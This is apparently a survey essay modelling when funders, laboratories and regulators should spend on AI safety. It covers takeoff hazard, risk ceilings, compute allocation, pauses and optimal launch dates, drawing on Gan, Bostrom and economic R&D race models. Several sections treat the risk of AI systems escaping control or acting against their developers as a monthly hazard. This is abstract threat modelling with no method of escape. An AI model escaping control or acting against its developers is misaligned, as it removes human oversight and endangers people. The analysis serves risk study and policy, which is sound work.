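The same advances could make early work obsolete. Ord gave early research a low value in his essay for the Global Priorities Project, partly because people might build better tools later. The effect on the schedule depends on how the value is lost. With a constant hazard and linear success, if all research loses a fixed percentage of its value each year, the growth rate of effort doesn't change. The expected wait for AI is the same whenever the research is done, so early and late work lose the same proportion on average. The case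 for waiting gets stronger if the loss happens all at once, when AI researchers arrive. If half of the earlier work then becomes useless, a threefold gain has the effect of a sixfold one, and the best reserve for a six-month stretch rises from 38 to 62 percent. Gan finds a similar pattern for pauses in AI development, where waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge fades.

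AI labour could also be a reason to spend sooner. The post *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues that, because AI may arrive soon, funders should spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year on safety over the next two or three years. Higher salaries and larger organisations can't absorb that much, so the post recommends paying for automated research. In the model, this claim is about η, not a. If agents can work in parallel with less duplication than people, η rises, and a funder with a five-year median should spend faster.

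The choice between spending now and waiting therefore depends on whether today's agents can already do the work such a funder needs. The 2026 results suggest that they can do at least part of it for failures with good tests, so there is less to gain by waiting. For problems that nobody can yet score, more agents won't help much until someone works out how to check their results. A funder that expects to use AI researchers on those problems in two years should pay to develop those checks now, even though Chen and colleagues note that tests also need replacing as models improve.

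## Danger that accrues every month instead of at one moment

The funders' models treat danger as *transition risk*, which the world faces once, when transformative AI arrives. During a takeoff, however, a laboratory that automates its own research could spend a year or more running systems that might escape its control. A safety method finished in the third month would then protect people in every month after that.

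### One exposure or several

In the earlier example, where the deadline is known to be four years away, the funder does best by spending one of its four units of money each year, because only the total on the last day counts.

Suppose instead that catastrophe can strike at the end of every year. Without safety work the hazard is 0.5 each time, and each unit of progress divides it by about 2.7. The funder should now spend 3.05 units in the first year, then 0.71, 0.20 and 0.04. This produces less research than the even split (3.2 units instead of 4), but it cuts the chance of catastrophe over the four years from 24.8 to 15.5 percent, because research lowers the hazard on every date that follows it and first-year research therefore helps on all four. The figures are illustrative.

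The general rule uses the *catastrophe hazard* λ(t), the chance per month that catastrophe strikes now if it has not struck already. Adding it up over the whole dangerous period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, for example, adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of 11 percent. Let S be safety knowledge, in units that make the hazard proportional to e^(−S). A little extra knowledge at time t then lowers every later hazard by the same proportion, so its shadow value is the hazard still ahead:

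v_S(t) = ∫ λ(u) du, over all dates u from t until the danger ends

v_S' = −λ(t)

In the basic model, the shadow value of progress, v_S, falls as possible arrival dates pass. Here it falls as each month's danger passes, so knowledge gained later is worth less even when the timetable is known. If all the danger falls on the last day, v_S stays constant until then and the even split is best again.

### State risk and step risk

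Gan's preprint on risk ceilings (posted October 2026, revised November) divides the danger from AI into two kinds, following Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *State risk* accrues for every month that a model of a given capability is in use, because each month gives it more chances to act against its developers. *Step risk* accrues with every gain in capability. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which applies the same mathematical model to agreements between countries, describes step risk as the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A mountaineer faces both kinds, because the cold does more harm the longer the climb takes, while the risk of a fall depends on the distance climbed.

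With F for capability, which runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that dominates top human experts, the catastrophe hazard is

λ = (w(F) + k(F) F') e^(−S)

Here w(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and F' is the pace of development. Knowledge S reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves them.

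If a laboratory develops at half the pace, it spends twice as long at each capability level and takes on twice the state risk there. Its step risk over the whole climb stays the same. Going slower therefore reduces the total danger only if the extra months produce enough knowledge to outweigh the extra exposure. (Some economists call step risk "transition risk", although it doesn't fall on a single date.)

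Both F and S grow with compute. The pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it and with the strength of the laboratory's own models, which do the research. For the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start. Gan assumes that half of the usual rate of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because a laboratory learns something just by studying the models it has deployed. The other half rises with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety.

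### Where the scenario's numbers come from

Gan's numbers describe one worked example by the AI Futures Project, plus assumptions of his own.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Probability if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
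| Delay before a rival catches up | About 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Share of the danger in the second half of the climb in capability | Three quarters | Gan's assumption |
| Split between state and step risk at full speed | Half each | Gan's assumption |
| Later hazard removed by a month of research at the usual 5 percent share of compute | 8.3% | Fitted to the 40% |

Capability rises slowly at first and reaches its halfway point only after 15.1 months, so three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. At full speed, the monthly hazard starts at 0.0047 and ends at 1.20, which would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month.

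Gan gets the 8.3 percent by treating the 40 percent case as a one-year delay at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual share and compute does not grow. A 75 percent probability is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent probability is 0.511. At 0.0861 units of knowledge a month, the year adds 1.03 units, which leaves 36 percent of the hazard, or 0.493. Hazard during the delay adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511. Nobody has measured safety research in these units, so its productivity in this scenario rests on one group's guess about a policy and on Gan's reading of that policy as a delay. If the guess had been 50 percent, a month of research would remove 5.8 percent of later hazard, and if it had been 30 percent, 11 percent.

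The 75 percent figure is also at the high end. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates aren't directly comparable with his because they cover all the ways the century might go, while his assumes a full-speed takeoff.

A funder who acts before the takeoff has all of this danger ahead. If early knowledge keeps its value and each unit of progress R adds one unit to S, the months of danger reduce to a success function like those in the funders' models:

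Q(R) = e^(−H₀ e^(−R))

H₀ is the cumulative hazard without the funder's work. If H₀ is 1.386, the chance of coming through safely is 25 percent, and successive halvings of the hazard raise it to 50, 71 and 84 percent. Returns increase only while the cumulative hazard is above 1, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability above 63 percent. At any of the lower estimates, returns diminish from the first unit. A funder therefore has much less reason to save up for a late push than under the S-curve that Cook and Corlouer use, which has a long flat stretch at the bottom.

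### A ceiling on danger and a deadline on delay

The AI Futures Project suggests capping the existential risk each company may run per month, for example at 1 percent. Gan asks whether a regulator could guarantee such a cap while also guaranteeing that no capability level arrives more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The limit on delay represents the lead over a rival, who could overtake at any capability level.

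His total ceiling is 4.92 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. He chose it so that, at the fitted productivity, a laboratory that slows down just enough to stay within it uses exactly the 12 months.

Keeping both promises requires a minimum amount of knowledge by the end of the takeoff:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model has a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling.
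2. Dividing a hazard by 57 takes ln 57, or about 4.05, units of knowledge. That is 5.8 halvings.
3. With all its compute on safety research, the laboratory learns 2.74 times as fast as usual, or 0.236 units a month. Each halving takes 2.9 months, and 4.05 units take 17.2 months.
4. The takeoff can last at most 30 months, the 18 at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay.

The 17.2 months fit within 30 as long as the productivity of safety research is at least 57 percent of its fitted value. Below that, no rule makes it possible to keep both promises, however the laboratory arranges its work. The calculation favors the regulator because it ignores step risk and allocates no compute to building the models.

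Gan then constructs a policy that does allow development. For the first year, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research and trains no stronger model. Its compute quadruples in that time, so when development resumes, 12.5 percent of the new total is as much compute as 50 percent was a year earlier. The laboratory then follows the full-speed path one year late and puts the other 87.5 percent into safety research.

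This policy needs 4.74 units of knowledge instead of 4.05, because step risk doubles the hazard at the last milestone. It meets both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. At 69 percent, the first year yields 1.96 units, the 18 months of development yield the other 2.78, and the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 2 percent at the fitted productivity. For productivity between 57 and 69 percent of the fitted value, Gan has not found a policy that works or proved that none exists.

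Customers get no service for 30 months. They lose only 13 percent of the value of their services over five years, because compute grows so fast that the later years dominate the total. A regulator confident in the fitted productivity could choose a plan with 7.5 months of learning and some service during development, which would cut the five-year loss to 4.1 percent and leave a risk of 8 percent. Better evidence about how much research reduces the risk would therefore reduce the service customers must give up for a guarantee.

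### How far to trust the ceiling result

The learn-first policy keeps the risk low because its hazard reaches the ceiling of 0.0492 only at the end. A hazard at the ceiling for all 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than full speed.

A ceiling can increase the risk of catastrophe if research turns out weak. With productivity at half its fitted value, a laboratory that slows down to obey the ceiling takes 25 months longer than at full speed, and the probability of catastrophe rises by 6.6 points because the lower hazard lasts for many more months. In this comparison, Gan rescales the danger so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk. Without that rescaling, weaker research raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent but adds a 33-month delay. The laboratory misses the deadline under the ceiling in both versions.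 A rule that fixes shares of compute has the opposite weakness, because its dates stay the same whatever the productivity but the risk varies.

Learning first also depends on early knowledge still working on later models. This assumption is the most open to doubt, because the learning year takes place on the weakest models of the takeoff. If half of that knowledge is lost over the takeoff, the policy needs 107 percent of the fitted productivity, so it would fail even if the fitted value were right. Some other policy might still keep both promises, since in that case Gan rules out every policy only if productivity is below 49 percent of the fitted value. If the takeoff at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, the two thresholds fall to 50 and 59 percent, but the cost to customers over five years rises to 43 percent.

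Gan reports that the thresholds of 57 and 69 percent don't change when the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent, because he lowers the ceiling along with the risk, to 0.0102 a month in the 25 percent case. A regulator who kept the original ceiling would have a much easier task. By the same four steps, a 25 percent risk would require the final hazard to fall by a factor of 12. That takes 10.5 months of learning at the fitted productivity, so the first threshold would drop to about 35 percent. At a 10 percent risk, about six months would be enough. These last figures are illustrative. So whether the two promises conflict depends heavily on how dangerous the takeoff is.

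### When to spend compute on safety

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) drops the ceiling. The regulator instead minimises cumulative hazard, subject to the same 12-month deadline and a cap on the services customers lose. The main cap is 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth.

With the cap at this level and all the extra safety compute coming from customers, a constant safety share can rise from 5 to 14.8 percent, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Changing the share over time lowers the risk further under the same cap, to 52.1 percent with one switch partway through and 51.0 percent with twelve stages. The twelve-stage rule starts with more than a third of all compute on safety and cuts the share at every stage until it is back at 5 percent halfway up the capability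 scale.

The knowledge costate explains part of this pattern. At each date, the last unit of compute in safety must be worth as much as the last unit serving customers. The value of the safety unit is proportional to the remaining hazard, which shrinks over time, while the value of the customer unit grows because total compute and model quality both rise. By a rough calculation from Gan's formula, over the first 15 months of the full-speed path, growing compute lowers the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute by about 10 percent a month, rising quality by about 7 percent, and the decline in remaining hazard by about 4 percent. The last effect is the smallest because three quarters of the hazard still lies ahead at month 15.

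Most of the front-loading in this scenario occurs because diverting compute from customers sacrifices the least early on. The result therefore doesn't give an outside donor a reason to spend early, since the donor's money was never going to serve customers. The front-loading is also in the share of compute spent on safety, rather than the amount. Total compute grows almost sixfold in 15 months and eightfold in 18, so 5 percent of it at the end equals 40 percent of the starting stock. The laboratory finishes the takeoff with roughly as much compute on safety as it had at the beginning.

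The optimal schedule can switch from front-loading to back-loading if safety research becomes more productive as models improve. In Gan's calibration, productivity would have to grow by more than 5.5 percent a month and more than about threefold over the takeoff. Gan assumes learning depends on the share of compute, not its amount. If the amount matters too, with square-root returns, growing compute no longer affects the ratio.

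The extra compute could also come from capability research, but taking it from there delays every milestone. The table shows the probability of catastrophe under the best twelve-stage rules Gan found. The last two columns differ in whether customers can use the compute that capability research frees up when the takeoff ends.

| Services customers may lose | Customers pay for everything | Research may also pay, freed compute serves customers | Research may also pay, freed compute can't serve customers |
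|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

In the first row, taking compute only from customers comes within 0.91 points of the best rule found that also slows research. This holds only for the small budget. With the largest budget, the gap widens to between 9 and 15.5 points, because customers have so little compute left that taking each further unit from them loses a lot of value. Gan searched only rules with a limited number of stages and did not prove that any of them is the best possible.

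If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the twelve-stage rule lowers it to 13.8 percent and the 0.91-point gap shrinks to 0.33. Whether the compute should come from research or customers doesn't depend on the risk level, but does depend on how a laboratory divides its compute. Gan assumes that half goes to capability research. If the share is above 64 percent, slowing research sacrifices less, however much compute customers can use. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that figure includes internal use, free users and some safety work.

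The rules also assume that safety work doesn't speed up capability research. Gan tested 13 versions of the safety technology to see how much a regulator loses by fixing constant shares before knowing which version is true. In the ten versions without this speedup, the loss at the small budget is at most 0.15 points. With the speedup, it reaches 5.9 points if freed compute can serve customers, because a regulator who had known about the speedup could have had more safety work done.

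### Forerunners in environmental and growth economics

Economists modeled catastrophe hazards long before anyone applied them to AI. Gan traces his equation to environmental models by Maureen Cropper (1976), Harry Clarke and William Reed (1994), and Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel (1996), in which the probability of a catastrophe depends on a stock that the planner controls. Clarke and Reed wrote about collapse caused by pollution, and Tsur and Zemel about global warming. In Gan's version, capability raises the danger, and he adds a second stock, safety knowledge, that lowers the danger. The laboratory has to build both from the same compute.

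A second line of work studies how much growth a society should give up for safety. Charles Jones (2016) divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a draft first circulated in 2019, divides scientists between consumption and safety technology. According to Gan, both models shift resources towards safety as society gets richer, provided that extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, because a rich society then gains little from consuming more compared with what it could lose.

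This is the opposite of front-loading because the models make different assumptions about the value of consumption and how long the danger lasts. Gan's cap on lost services gives a unit of service the same weight at every date, so growing wealth never makes services less important relative to safety. In his model, the danger also ends with the takeoff, so the remaining hazard shrinks to zero. A planner who expects danger to last for generations has reason to follow the growth models, while a laboratory in an 18-month takeoff is closer to Gan's case.

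*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, latest version January 2026) separates risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress, as Gan does. It finds that faster development can lower total risk when standing still is dangerous. Technology in their model has only one dimension, so the planner chooses only how fast to advance, while Gan's laboratory can also choose a direction by moving compute between capability and safety. Jones has since studied AI directly, asking in 2024 when AI progress should stop and in 2025 how much to spend on reducing its risks.

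## When safety effort or a pause changes the arrival date

The funders' models treat the forecast for AI as fixed, regardless of which grants are made. But some safety research also makes AI more capable, and some influence leads to rules that slow development. A planner who expects either effect has to let the arrival hazard depend on effort. A government or a leading laboratory may have enough control to treat the arrival date itself as a decision.

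### What an arrival gains or loses

Let V be the planner's discounted chance of eventual success if AI has not arrived yet and the planner acts as well as possible from now on. If AI arrives today, the planner has Q(R) instead, the chance that AI goes well with the research finished so far. The possibility of arrival therefore changes the planner's prospects at a rate of h(Q − V) per year. If the last dollar of effort changes the hazard by h'(x), it changes this term by h'(x)(Q − V), and the condition for the last dollar becomes

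v_R η x^(η−1) + h'(x)(Q − V) = v_M

The shadow values here are those of a planner who has reached the present date without AI arriving. Work that hastens AI has a positive h'(x), which reduces the work's value to the planner when V exceeds Q. Work that delays AI gains value for the same reason. If V is below Q, the signs reverse and the planner would prefer AI to come sooner.

V can easily be below Q. If research has stopped, so that Q never changes, and the hazard h is constant, then V is Q × h/(h + d), where d is the discount rate. With a median arrival date five years away and a discount rate of 2 percent, V is 87 percent of Q. At that median and discount rate, delay helps only if the chance of success, averaged over later arrival dates with near dates weighted most, is at least 14 percent higher than today's chance. With a median 24 years away, it has to be at least 69 percent higher.

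The reason for discounting now matters too. When the forecast is fixed, a pandemic and a solution found by somebody else have the same effect on the schedule, but they have opposite effects on the value of delay. Suppose the forecast has the five-year median and Q is constant at 50 percent. If the whole 2 percent discount rate represents catastrophes, V is 44 percent and delay does harm. If 1.5 points of it represent a solution from elsewhere that guarantees success, V is 53 percent and delay helps.

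The basic model also understates the value of delay to a funder who has spent all its money. In that model, only the funder's budget pays for research, so once the money is gone, Q stops rising and V falls below Q. In reality, other people would keep doing research, so anyone using the model to value a delay must first add that research.

### Research that hastens AI and influence that delays it

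A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and research assistant, which could bring AGI sooner. Neither Cook and Corlouer's model nor Gan's comparison of pause dates includes such spillovers, but a rough calculation shows when they matter. In Cook and Corlouer's standard case, the discounted chance of success is 0.317. Suppose it is 0.10 if AGI arrives at once, as in their medium case. Raising this year's hazard of AGI arrival by one percentage point then lowers the chance of success by about 0.22 points. In the same model, an extra $400 million raises it by 1.5 points, so the spillover is equivalent to losing about $58 million. A $20 million research programme that hastened AI by this much would have to be unusually productive to be worthwhile.

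When safety work speeds up AI, the spillover acts like a tax on effort. If the tax is a tenth of the value of a saved dollar, and that value doesn't change, optimal effort falls by about 13 percent at η = 0.3. If the work instead delays AI by the same amount, optimal effort rises by about 16 percent. A funder with a fixed budget can't spend less overall, so it should move money towards work with smaller spillovers, or towards later dates, because V − Q shrinks as research accumulates.

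In Cook and Corlouer's model, influence helps only when AGI arrives, so its fast decay is a reason to buy it late. If influence also delays AGI by lowering the hazard, it helps in every year that it lasts, even long before AGI. The best schedule then includes more spending on influence early, when V − Q is largest.

### Choosing the date

Now suppose the planner can launch AI whenever it likes. If it launches at time t, the future goes well with probability e^(−dt) Q(t), because the world has to survive until then and the launch has to succeed. This probability rises with t as long as

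Q'/Q > d

The planner should wait while the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly background risk, and launch when the two are equal. At that point V equals Q, so the planner no longer gains from delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits the rule to a 2021 model by Binder.

If the risk of a disastrous launch falls at a constant rate s, the rule is to launch when that risk reaches d/(d + s). The table illustrates a case where the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year (s = 0.105).

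| Background risk per year | Launch risk the planner accepts | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 0.5% | 4.5% | 23 years |
| 2% | 16% | 11 years |
| 5% | 32% | 4 years |

A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but doesn't change the risk accepted at launch. If safety progress stops, the rule is to launch immediately, however dangerous that is, because a world that waits forever under a constant background risk is certain to end.

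Under this rule, safety research can also hasten AI without making it more capable. Suppose a government that fears losing a war assumes a background risk of 5 percent a year, and researchers publish a technique that cuts the launch risk from 60 to 40 percent. The government still launches when the risk falls to 32 percent, but it gets there almost four years earlier. A funder that assumed a fixed launch date would have credited the technique with cutting the risk by 20 percentage points.

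### An objective for people alive now

Binder's rule depends only on whether humanity's future goes well. Bostrom's paper instead takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Its objective is the expected remaining years of life of people alive now. Delay has a downside on this view because people die while they wait.

Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, or a death rate of 2.5 percent a year. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33 percent.

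When the planner can also wait for safety progress, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)

where m₀ is the death rate before launch and m₁ the rate afterwards. Since m₁ is tiny, this is almost exactly Binder's rule with ordinary deaths in place of the background risk. The waits in the table come from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the accepted risks are calculated from the formula.

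| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk the planner accepts | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Wait if the risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.0 year | 1.1 years |

An early launch is best when safety progress is very slow or very fast, and the longest waits are best at intermediate rates. When progress is slow, a year of waiting removes almost no risk and excludes 2.5 percent of the people who would have benefited. Fast progress soon makes the risk so low that further waiting brings little benefit.

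When Bostrom varies his assumptions, the best waits for fast progress change little, staying between 2.8 and 4.0 years if the risk starts at 50 percent and halves each year. The best waits for slow progress vary much more. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch at once. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent makes the best wait 29 years, because the centuries gained from a launch then count for little. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once, and if people value each extra year somewhat less than the last, the best wait is 4.4 years.

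### Hurry to AGI, then pause

Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. He therefore splits the wait into Phase 1, which ends when AGI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2, a deliberate pause before deployment. In one scenario, the risk falls by 5 percent a year during a five-year Phase 1. In Phase 2 it falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent after that.

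In this scenario, the best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent and 5 years if it is 95 percent. If the planner can also shorten Phase 1, and the initial risk is 50 percent or less, it should skip Phase 1 and do all its waiting afterwards. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the hazard condition, anything that hastens AGI during Phase 1 then counts as a benefit.

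His advice to pause briefly depends heavily on the assumed rates. In his main table, 32 of the 44 pauses longer than zero end exactly when one of the assumed stages of progress ends, and researchers have not measured how long the fast stage would last. The advice to hurry also depends on how quickly the risk falls in Phase 1. If it falls by 10 percent a year instead of 5, the best launch date for a 50 percent initial risk moves from 3.7 years before the default date to 11 months before it.

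Rates that rise and fall also make the best date harder to compute, since launching now can be better than launching in a month but much worse than launching in five years. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, ran into this problem when extending Charles Jones's economic model to allow pauses for safety work. The original program found pauses that were better only than others of similar length. The corrected program, released in August 2025, gives an optimal pause longer than zero in some cases.

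Bostrom also lets the planner test the system during the pause. The planner starts out unsure whether the risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five values in between, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk at that moment. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years and raises the risk slightly, because the planner launches systems earlier if they keep passing. Testing raises expected welfare in all eight scenarios, but only if the people in charge act on the results.

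### Objections to the objective

Readers of the online version objected mainly to what Bostrom's objective leaves out. One commenter, whom another reader identified as Jan Kulveit, argued that existing people care about more than their own years of life, and also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people also care about their parents, which favours an earlier launch, and that he had left the wish for humanity to survive for a later analysis.

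An objective that counts only existing people can support a long delay, depending on how much they care about what happens after they die. Suppose everyone alive values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of their own life, whether or not they live to see it. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, including this value raises the best wait from 9 to 17 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19 to 8 percent.

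Commenters disagreed about how strong this concern is. One thought it was strong and argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality. Another pointed to falling birth rates and to a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Neither kind of evidence measures the concern, so the 1,400 years above could be far too high or too low.

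Bostrom treats the person-affecting view as one component of a more plausible view, not as correct in itself, and defends working out its implications separately. But the choice of component largely determines how much launch risk is acceptable. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, launching is optimal at a 19 percent risk under his objective, and at 0.9 percent under Binder's if the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year. Both use the same mathematics, so the place to question either result is what is counted as a loss from waiting.

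### The value of a month's pause

Binder and Bostrom put all the danger from AI at the launch. Gan applies the same comparison to a takeoff, in which danger accrues every month. Suppose the laboratory stops development for a month at time t and afterwards follows the same path it would have followed anyway. Three quantities determine whether this helps:

- m, the knowledge the laboratory gains during the month
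- A(t), the cumulative hazard still ahead
- w(t), the monthly hazard of operating the current model while development stands still

The shadow value of knowledge is the hazard still ahead, so the month saves m × A(t). It also exposes the world to one more month of the current model. The net value of the month is

m A(t) − w(t)

If all the future hazard fell on a single launch date, Q would equal e^(−A) and grow at rate mA, so the condition mA = w would be Binder's rule with w as the background risk.

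At the start of Gan's scenario, the laboratory gains 0.0861 units of knowledge a month, the hazard ahead is 1.386, and the current model's hazard is 0.00235 a month. The value of a month is therefore 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117. A one-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

The value of a month's pause falls throughout the takeoff and turns negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is dangerous to operate, and little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce. The date depends on how compute is used during the pause. If the compute for capability research goes to safety research, knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast, a month's pause at the start is worth 0.255, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If all the compute serves customers instead, knowledge grows at half speed and pausing stops helping at month 14.8.

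These figures all assume the fitted productivity of safety research. If research produced no knowledge at all, any pause would add danger.

### When to start a year-long pause

Gan also asks when a laboratory should take a single 12-month pause, during which it moves its research compute to safety. He assumes that safety research becomes more productive as models improve, and that old knowledge fades as capability rises.

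| Productivity of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge that survives to the end | Best month to start | Fall in the probability of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Fall if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| 3 times | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
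| 3 times | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting is better only in the last row, where choosing the right month adds 3.1 points. Pausing at all adds at least 44 points in every row. A regulator who is unsure about the best month therefore loses little by pausing immediately, as long as it can pause only once and Gan's assumptions about danger hold. But even in the first row, the later hazard exceeds Gan's monthly ceiling, so a regulator bound by that ceiling would need more safety work than this pause provides.

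Much of the difference between Gan's immediate pause and Bostrom's pause after AGI comes from where each model starts. Gan's takeoff begins with AI that can fully automate software engineering. At its usual rate of learning, the laboratory in his model removes about 64 percent of later hazard per year, close to the 70 percent a year that Bostrom assumes for the first months after AGI. Bostrom's slow Phase 1 could therefore be largely over when Gan's takeoff begins.

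Bostrom and Gan do disagree about how dangerous it is to hold a finished system. In Bostrom's main model, waiting is harmful only because people keep dying and enjoy the benefits later. They die at a rate of about 0.002 a month, which is close to the hazard in Gan's first model. By the end of Gan's full-speed path, operating the final model carries a hazard of 0.60 a month, or a 45 percent chance of catastrophe in one month. If that figure is anywhere near right, a laboratory can't safely finish the system and then take a year to study it. Bostrom's advice is better suited to a laboratory that can reliably contain a finished system, and nobody can check whether a laboratory can do that until such a system exists.

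### Pauses that make things worse

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. Development may move to less careful actors or to the military. A temporary ban may become permanent, which would be a disaster under his objective.

He also worries that chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. In the hazard condition, the pause lowers h now and raises it later, and the planner gains only the difference. In Gan's model, the same growth in computing power helps, because it leaves more compute for safety when development resumes.

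The two views are compatible, because Gan's advantage depends on the laboratory keeping to the old pace when it resumes. Gan also simulates a year-long pause that starts at month 1.5, after which the laboratory returns to its full research share. The probability of catastrophe is then 20 percent, compared with 15 percent for the pause that repeats the old path from the start. This difference probably understates the danger that concerns Bostrom. Gan's step risk depends on how far capability advances, not how fast, so a sudden burst of progress leaves the laboratory less time to learn but is no more dangerous in itself.

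Bostrom finds a pause by a single leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and is less likely to become permanent, since it ends when a competitor catches up. It can last only as long as the developer's lead, which he estimates is now a few months. A pause of that length would cover the fast stage of safety progress in his scenario, but it is much shorter than the 12 months that Gan assumes.

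## What models of R&D races contribute

A leading developer can pause only while its lead lasts, so the best schedule for safety work depends partly on what rivals do. Economists have modelled research under the threat of a rival since the early 1970s, and models of AI races borrow many assumptions from this work.

### One project of unknown difficulty

In the simplest of these models, a firm without rivals seeks a prize, such as the profits from a new product, and gets nothing until it finishes the research. In 1971 Robert Lucas solved the case in which the firm knows how much progress the project needs, and *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) extended his solution. Spending has diminishing returns, as in the basic model, but the firm chooses its finishing date.

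A dollar spent later costs less in today's money, so the firm should spend more as the project advances. Effort grows at r/(1 − η), the same formula as for a safety funder with a known deadline, but r is now the firm's discount rate. The spending rate at the end depends on the prize, not the project's difficulty. With r at 8 percent and η at 0.3, the final rate is 3.4 percent of the prize per year, or $34 million for a $1 billion prize. A firm with a harder project starts at a lower rate and takes longer.

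Usually the firm doesn't know how much progress it needs. *Risky R & D with Rivalry* (Kamien and Schwartz, 1974) describes the firm's beliefs with a *completion rate*, the chance that the next unit of progress finishes the project, given that it is still unfinished. If Q(R) is the probability that R units are enough, the completion rate is Q'(R)/(1 − Q(R)).

Grossman and Shapiro found that the firm's spending at any stage depends only on what the unfinished project is worth at that stage. With the values above, the firm spends 3.4 percent of the project's worth each year. If the completion rate never falls, the project's worth rises as progress accumulates, and spending rises with it until the firm succeeds. If the rate falls for a while, spending may fall too, or the firm may give up. Frank Lichtenberg found that investment in R&D projects tends to increase as they approach completion.

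In the safety models, the completion rate rises throughout under a linear or S-shaped success function, but under the logarithmic function it falls until progress reaches 37 percent of the greatest possible difficulty. A firm that doesn't know even the order of magnitude of its task's difficulty may therefore become discouraged and cut its spending long before it has ruled out success.

### A rival with an unknown arrival date

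Kamien and Schwartz added a rival to a project of known cost in 1972, and their 1974 model kept the rival but made the project's difficulty unknown. In the 1974 model, the rival launches its product at a random date, with a hazard rate that never decreases, and whoever finishes first takes the whole prize. Most parts of this model have a counterpart in safety planning.

| Firm with a rival | Safety funder with an AI deadline |
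|---|---|
| Hazard of the rival's launch | Arrival hazard h(t) |
| Probability that the rival has not launched yet | Survival probability G(t) |
| Accumulated research effort | Progress R(t) |
| Chance that this much effort completes the project | Success function Q(R) |
| Prize, which the firm collects when it finishes | Good outcome, which depends on progress when AI arrives |
| Money unspent at the rival's launch, which the firm keeps | Money unspent at arrival, which is worthless |

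Kamien and Schwartz proved that if the completion rate never falls, a firm's planned spending rises until somebody finishes. A rival makes the project worth less, so the firm may not start it. If the firm does start, it may spend less early in the project and more later than it would without a rival, though Kamien and Schwartz could not show that this always happens.

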